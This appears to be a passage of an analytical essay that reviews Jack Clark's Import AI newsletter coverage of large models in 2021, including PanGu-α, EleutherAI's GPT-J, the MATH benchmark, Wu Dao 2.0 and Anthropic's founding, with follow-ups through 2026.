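Clark misread the results when he wrote that PanGu "does extraordinarily well" on challenging Chinese benchmarks. The benchmark scores are all for the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, and many are modest. After a few examples, the 13-billion-parameter version picked the right idiom from ten options 71 per cent of the time. It scored 46 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33. On one reading test, it gave the exact answer to fewer than 10 per cent of the questions.

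The only results for the big model are its perplexity and some samples. Zeng and colleagues considered about 90 per cent of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. It did worse on long answers to questions. When they asked how to train a cat, its answer included advice to brush the cat's teeth and avoid hot water, with the contradictory explanation that hot water easily hurts cats because they tolerate heat so well.

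### The Pile and the first copies of GPT-3

EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers, planned to build and publish a model the size of GPT-3. In issue 231, in January, Clark called it "a mysterious AI research collective" and reported its first step, a dataset called The Pile. It contains 800 gigabytes of text, including scientific papers, computer code, patents, court opinions, books, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt company Enron. He praised its makers for examining the sentiments associated with certain words in different parts of the dataset. In the acknowledgements, they thanked a Google programme, the TensorFlow Research Cloud, for computing power, and Clark asked whether Google would stand behind whatever people did with the finished model.

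Clark returned to this in *Import AI 241*, on 22 March, when EleutherAI released models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger had about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. Clark wrote that Google was by then supplying EleutherAI with computing worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, and knew what it was for. Yet Google had published AI principles, and its own ethics team had written about the dangers of such models. His complaint, which he summed up as "Factories are opinions", was that Google had views about the software it made in its data centres but apparently none about what others made there.

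Some readers thought this was a judgment about who deserves computing power. Clark, who had co-written the GPT-3 paper, replied that he was "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI had been open about its aims, but he was bothered that nobody outside Google could tell who at the company had made the decision.

By this time, training text was no longer much of an obstacle. In the same issue, Clark reported that the Allen Institute for AI had put another 800 gigabytes of cleaned English online, which cost about $100 to download. EleutherAI still needed far more computing power.

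### Six to nine months

The participants in the October 2020 discussion of GPT-3, which van der Merwe summarised in issue 236, estimated that the leading developers had six to nine months to set norms before others widely reproduced such models. Counted from October, that period ended between April and July 2021.

The estimate looks very good by parameter count. The PanGu-α paper came out in April, and the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May. But PanGu-α received far less training than GPT-3, and neither model was available to download at full size. EleutherAI's best model in July 2021, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters.

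*PanGu-Σ* (2023), a paper on Huawei's next large model, lists others with hundreds of billions of parameters that followed GPT-3, including Megatron-Turing from NVIDIA and Microsoft, Gopher from DeepMind, PaLM from Google, OPT from Meta and BLOOM from an international group of volunteers. Outside researchers could first get the trained parameters of a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022, when Meta released OPT, and BLOOM followed in July. That summer Tsinghua University had an open model that was somewhat better than the original GPT-3. The paper *GLM-130B* reports a lead of 5 per cent on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and of 0.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam.

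GPT-3 therefore took about 19 to 21 months from the discussion to be "widely reproduced", more than twice the estimate. The participants were right that no company would keep a monopoly, but they underestimated how much money and engineering a full copy required. OpenAI and two other companies did publish joint guidelines for deploying language models, but only in June 2022, a month after OPT.

### The case for measurement

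Researchers launched SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, in early 2019 because models had become too good at its predecessor, GLUE. In issue 230, Clark reported that Google had reached an average score of 90, against 89.8 for people, overtaking Microsoft, which had led for a few days with 89.9. He asked how anyone can know what further progress means once a benchmark is saturated.

A month later, in *Import AI 235*, Clark recommended GEM, a collection of 11 datasets for testing how well models write. Such tests are harder to design than SuperGLUE because a text can have many good summaries or simplifications, and he expected only "somewhat fuzzy" signals from GEM. He wrote that more and better tests would make it easier to draw up sensible policies on deploying AI.

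The plainest statement of his view is in the same issue, in an item on robots: "Measurement is a prerequisite to sensible policymaking". Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, wanted the United States to bring back a survey of manufacturing technology that it had cut in the 1990s, and to ask firms each year whether they used technologies such as robots and machine learning. French data suggested that companies that add robots also add jobs, but the American government did not collect the data needed to check this in the United States.

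Clark did some of this work himself as co-chair of the 2021 AI Index, which tracked research, investment and the diversity of researchers. It reported that the cost of training an image classifier to a standard level on rented machines had fallen from about $2,000 in 2017 to $7.43 in 2020. In issue 240, Clark wrote that better tracking would reduce the "information asymmetries" between companies and everyone else, and he hoped governments would pay for such work within a few years. In issue 234, he told readers that he had also joined an OECD group that would help governments find out how much computing power their countries had and needed for AI.

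The easiest things to measure may matter least for policy, a problem with this programme that Clark partly conceded. The Index team had trouble finding data on the ethical side of AI, because researchers mostly tested for bias with one-off methods that nobody could compare over time. A regulator also learns little from a SuperGLUE score of 90 about what a model might do once millions of people use it.

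Training compute affected law more directly than anything else Clark wanted to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times GPT-3's total. Compute is a better measure than parameter count, which would have ranked PanGu-α above GPT-3.

### The MATH benchmark

By March, Clark had found a hard enough test in MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. It was the lead item in issue 240, which he subtitled "One area where just scaling things up doesn't help". He called its difficulty good news and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it".

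Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, sorted the problems into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Every problem has one final answer, such as 2/3, so a program can mark it automatically. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. (There are seven: one with two yellows and six with two different colours.)

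The researchers gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The models did far worse:

| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | 6.9% |
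| GPT-3, after fine-tuning | 13 billion | 5.6% |
| GPT-3, with eight examples | 175 billion | 5.2% |

The models differed in training as well as size. The GPT-2 models had first trained on 23 gigabytes of extra mathematics exercises, which OpenAI did not allow for GPT-3. The exercises helped so much that the smallest GPT-2 did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on them.

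If accuracy kept rising at the same rate with each multiplication of size, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to get 40 per cent. The smallest and largest GPT-2 are enough to reproduce this figure:

(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28 percentage points per factor of ten

(40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26 factors of ten

1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵

They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. The arithmetic is correct, but it extrapolates across another 26 orders of magnitude from models whose sizes differ by a factor of 15, and it assumes that only size changes.

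In another experiment, which turned out to matter more, they had the largest GPT-2 write out a solution before answering. Its accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, probably because one wrong step led to others. They suggested that written solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes along the way, and they later did. In June 2022 Google's Minerva got 50 per cent by writing out its reasoning many times for each problem and taking the most common answer. It had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, had asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict the best score by then, and they had expected about 13 per cent. In 2024 OpenAI's o1, which had learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering, got about 95 per cent on a sample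 of 500 MATH problems, which left little room for the test to measure further progress.

The "long, long way" Clark saw to a solution took three and a half years, with the first half covered in 15 months. His subtitle was right about the models of the time, but scaling helped once models had more mathematics to learn from and room to work through problems.

Researchers then moved on to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) is a collection of more than 30,000 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. When it came out in April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 69.3 per cent.

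By the autumn, AI was solving problems whose answers nobody knew. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

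Research mathematics has no answer key like the one that made MATH easy to mark. Alpöge instead published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Dozens compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers went through the proof. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians expect to spend years working out the ideas in the proof.

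## The founding of Anthropic and Wu Dao 2.0, late May and June 2021

On 28 May 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei announced Anthropic, the "something new" that Clark had left OpenAI to work on. Four days later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-funded institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0. Its 1.75 trillion parameters would make it the largest model yet, ahead of Google's Switch Transformer. Clark told his readers about Anthropic in his next issue but did not mention Wu Dao 2.0 in the first three issues after its launch.

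### The first $124 million

Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. It planned to develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning that people can direct and explain what they do, and that they keep working in unfamiliar conditions. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) gave GPT-3 as an example of the problem with existing systems. The model had absorbed biases from the internet that researchers found hard to identify, let alone explain.

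Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the businessman James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn had been funding research on existential risk for years, and Moskovitz's foundation was a major funder of AI safety, so some of the main backers already shared the founders' concerns. The $124 million was a large sum for a research group but an eighth of what Catanzaro expected a single training run to cost within five years.

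Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not fix how much weight the benefit gets, and only shareholders can sue over it, so this legal form allows a company to put safety first but does little to force it to. In 2023 Anthropic added a trust whose members own no shares and can appoint some of its directors.

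### Why the founders left, and whether they sped up the race

In the announcement, the founders gave no reasons for leaving OpenAI. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* collects two early explanations. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the split, reported that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Daniela Amodei said in March 2022 that the group had wanted to work together on a "focused kind of research bet".

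NDTV's *Better to follow your own vision* reports that Dario Amodei has since described the split as a difference of vision. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the Microsoft deal or commercialisation itself had caused it, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said that the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that it was more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. Both accounts could be true if the differences surfaced over the Microsoft deal, but the anonymous sources and Amodei disagree about how much the deal mattered.

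Critics object that people worried about dangerous AI helped start the AI race and then founded another company to compete in it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, makes this case about eight people who worked together at OpenAI and later founded, led or advised Anthropic. Most of them had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The essay concedes that Ilya Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI, officially directed the scaling of those models.

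Anthropic gave its general answer in a March 2023 essay on AI safety. It expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic took part. It argued that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models. It also hoped to influence how the rest of the industry behaved. As evidence of restraint, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research before releasing it.

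The dispute mostly depends on what would have happened without these people. By mid-2021, companies in China and South Korea had announced models of GPT-3's size, so OpenAI could not have kept the method to itself for long. But those companies followed a method OpenAI had already published, so their success is much weaker evidence of when anyone would have tried it without GPT-3. Anthropic's argument from restraint has also weakened, since the company now competes to release the most capable models.

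### What Clark told his readers

Clark did not mention the company in *Import AI 250*, four days before the announcement. He covered it in *Import AI 251*, on 31 May, in an item titled "What I've been up to recently". He wrote that he had co-founded Anthropic with "a bunch of my most treasured colleagues and collaborators" and that they would have more to share later in the year. Most of the item is a job advertisement. He was looking for technical people to measure and assess Anthropic's systems and to help governments get more information about AI, and he invited anyone with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea" about AI policy to email him. He did not mention the funding, the investors or the reasons for leaving OpenAI.

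In issues 252 to 254, Clark commented on other organisations' large models without mentioning Anthropic. Readers who had missed issue 251 would not have learned from these issues that he had co-founded a company that planned to build its own. In *Import AI 254*, on 21 June, he wrote that he was trying to make himself more "legible" as a policy actor, because his main policy idea was "demanding legibility from AI systems and the people building them". The next item advertised a job at the AI Index, and in it he noted that he co-chaired the Index.

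### Wu Dao 2.0

BAAI had introduced Wu Dao 1.0 in March as China's first home-grown "super-scale intelligent model system", Synced (2021) reported. *Large Language Models for Chinese* describes the system's four separate models: Wen Yuan, which writes text; Wen Lan, which links text with images and video; Wen Hui, which also writes text; and Wen Su, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. The largest, Wen Hui, had 11.3 billion parameters. More than 100 scientists from universities and companies had worked on the project, led by the Tsinghua computer scientist Jie Tang.

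Much of the press described Wu Dao 2.0 as one giant model that could write poems, draw pictures and predict protein structures. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, found that it was again a series of models. They list these parts:

| Part | Task | Parameters | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan 2.0 | Text in Chinese and English | 11 billion (dense), 198 billion (mixture of experts) | June 2021 |
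| Wen Lan 2.0 | Linking text and images | 5.3 billion | October 2021 |
| CogView | Drawing images from captions | 4 billion | May 2021 |
| M6 | Text and images | 100 billion (mixture of experts) | March 2021 |
| The 1.75-trillion-parameter model | Unclear | 1.75 trillion | None |

The largest versions of the four documented parts add up to about 307 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the headline total. Alibaba had published a trillion-parameter variant of M6 the day before the launch, but replacing the smaller M6 with that variant raises the sum to only about 1.2 trillion.

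The training data came to 4.9 terabytes. According to Analytics India Magazine, 2.5 terabytes were Chinese image data, 1.2 were Chinese text and 1.2 were English text from EleutherAI's dataset, The Pile. (The Pile itself is smaller, but its makers repeated the better parts during training, which brings it to about 1.2 terabytes, so that is probably the figure BAAI used.)

### FastMoE

FastMoE, software for training mixture-of-experts models, allowed BAAI to train a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Google's software for such models was designed for Google's own chips. FastMoE runs on ordinary graphics processors and works with PyTorch, a programming library most AI researchers already used.

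Each processor holds a few experts and a copy of the rest of the network. When a batch of tokens reaches an expert layer, the router chooses the experts for each token. The processors first exchange counts of the tokens they will send each other, so that each can set aside the right amount of memory, and then exchange the tokens. Each processor sorts its tokens by expert and handles each group in one large matrix multiplication, which is much faster than many small ones. It then returns the results, and the tokens go back into their original order.

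With E experts on each of P processors, a layer has E × P experts, so doubling the number of processors doubles the layer's expert parameters with almost no extra arithmetic per token. A model can therefore set a parameter record with fairly little computation. In October 2021, Alibaba published a version of M6 with 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. By Ding and Xiao's figures, its training took 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's. CSET nevertheless said that parameter count "is generally a good indicator of a model's power", though it acknowledged that the relationship was not one-to-one.

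### CogView and the benchmark claims

Outsiders could examine CogView better than any other part of Wu Dao 2.0 because its developers at Tsinghua, Alibaba and BAAI published a paper and later the trained model. CogView generates images the way DALL-E does, but DALL-E used CLIP to pick the best samples. CogView's developers instead fine-tuned it to caption images and kept the samples from which it could best predict the original caption.

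The CogView paper reported that the model beat DALL-E on MS-COCO by the Fréchet inception distance. This measure runs real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the statistics of the resulting vectors. A lower distance means that the two sets look more alike. CogView was clearly ahead only when the researchers blurred all the images first, and the two models were about equal on sharp images. OpenAI had also reported blurred results for DALL-E, because compressing images into tokens loses fine detail whatever the transformer does. CogView worked from machine translations of the English captions, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

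At the launch, BAAI claimed that Wu Dao 2.0 had set records on nine benchmarks, ahead of GPT-3, CLIP, DALL-E and models from Google and Microsoft. The tests ranged from labelling images to learning language tasks from a few examples, so different models in the series probably set different records. Ding and Xiao add that the comparison with GPT-3 may be unfair on some tests because the researchers worded the prompts differently. CSET pointed out within days that BAAI had not published a paper on the results. Almost two years later, Ding and Xiao still found none that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Outsiders never got to test it, and there is no good evidence that it was better than GPT-3 at anything.

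*Import AI 252*, Clark's first issue after the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, has nothing on the model. VentureBeat, however, used his earlier remarks to explain it, calling Wu Dao 2.0 the latest example of what "OpenAI policy director Jack Clark calls model diffusion". Clark had written those remarks about a Korean model in issue 251, the day before the launch. He had left OpenAI five months earlier, as he told readers in the item directly above the one VentureBeat drew on.

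He did write about BAAI's ambitions in April 2022, when he discussed a long survey of large models by Chinese researchers in *Import AI 290*. He thought the survey mattered mainly as a signal that well-funded, government-linked groups wanted to build very big models, and noticed that it was "pretty similar" to a survey from Stanford. According to Ding and Xiao, readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in the Chinese survey that same month.

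### Model diffusion

The Korean model was HyperCLOVA, which the internet company Naver had announced on 25 May with 204 billion parameters. In issue 251, Clark treated it as part of "generative model diffusion", the spread of GPT-3-style models to more developers. His other examples were EleutherAI, Huawei's PanGu-α and smaller projects at Russia's Sberbank and the French company LightOn. He thought countries cared about this because such models "reflect and magnify" their training data, and therefore the culture it comes from. Naver (2021) promised "AI sovereignty" for Korea and said HyperCLOVA was trained on 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-3.

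That multiple is large mainly because GPT-3 was trained on so little Korean text. Naver's corpus had about 560 billion tokens, and dividing by 6,500 gives about 86 million tokens of Korean for GPT-3, or 0.02 per cent of its dataset. Clark sensibly wanted more technical details before accepting that the two models were comparable. Naver's researchers published a paper that autumn describing a version with 82 billion parameters.

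In *Import AI 253*, Clark reported the release of EleutherAI's next model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to. EleutherAI published the trained model and a website where people could try it. Clark called this typical of a "multi-polar AI world" in which more and more developers would each choose their own strategy. He again asked why Google was supplying the computing power without explaining itself. He wrote that he was glad EleutherAI had at least published its reasons, though he did not agree with all of them.

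GPT-J also shows how little parameter counts reveal about diffusion. EleutherAI trained it on 400 billion tokens, ten times as many as PanGu-α got, so its training took

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

GPT-J used roughly a quarter of PanGu-α's training compute, although it has only 3 per cent as many parameters. In August, Clark reported in *Import AI 263* that fans of My Little Pony had fine-tuned GPT-J on fan fiction, and announced "the era of DIY AI". Nobody outside BAAI could have fine-tuned the 1.75-trillion-parameter Wu Dao.

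### Google's scaled vision transformer

The lead item in issue 253 was about a Google model that volunteers could not have copied, a vision transformer with nearly two billion parameters trained on three billion images. Vision transformers process small patches of an image as if they were words. The model set a new ImageNet record of 90.45 per cent.

Clark was more interested in how the model performed with few labelled examples. With only ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, under 1 per cent of the usual training set, it still reached 84.86 per cent. He took this as a sign that larger networks are more efficient learners. The researchers did find that larger models needed fewer examples, but this model had already trained on more than 2,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and those were labelled too, mostly by software. The ten examples partly served to match categories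 it already knew to ImageNet's names for them.

Clark headed the issue "The scaling will continue until performance saturates" and added that this would apparently not happen for a while. The researchers had found some levelling off already. They described the error rate E as a function of training compute C with

E(C) = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where a, b, c and d are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as compute grows, but c remains however much anyone spends. (The constant d keeps the error finite when compute is close to zero.) A year later, Google's best score on ImageNet was only about half a point higher. Clark was right about scaling in general, but ImageNet was nearly used up as a way to measure it.

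The three billion images were Google's own, and it did not share them. A week later, Clark covered another Google vision model, a mixture of experts that could match the best dense model while needing as little as half the compute to run. He concluded that companies able to train big models might widen their profit margins faster than others, so that "the rich (might) get richer". Smaller developers were getting models like GPT-J while the largest companies were pulling further ahead.

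### Anthropic, Chinese models and Import AI in 2026

Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. By then, Anthropic had begun to reverse-engineer small language models and had developed basic methods for making larger ones "helpful and harmless". Today Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make some of the world's most capable models.

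In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, Anthropic has shown that it will give up some speed for safety, but the delay gives everyone else very little extra time.

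Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, though these are some months behind the best American models. Some of that work goes back to Wu Dao. Jie Tang's group at Tsinghua worked with the company Zhipu to develop Wen Hui, also known as GLM, into a long series of models. Yang Zhilin, a co-author of the original GLM paper, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Clark called Kimi 2 "a great Chinese open weight model" in the headline of *Import AI 421* in 2025. The smaller, documented parts of Wu Dao therefore had more lasting influence than the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

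Clark still writes Import AI, and in early 2026 its About page listed him as Anthropic's head of policy. He also still follows who can train large models. In *Import AI 480*, he covered Core Automation, a start-up that had trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two groups of chips about 9,000 miles apart. He thinks such methods could let more people build powerful systems without a single enormous data centre.

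The same issue opens with a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem from 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark wrote that "we are in the singularity", meaning a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. In early 2021 he put an asterisk beside OpenAI's name to remind readers that he used to work there. The item on the proof has no such note about Anthropic.
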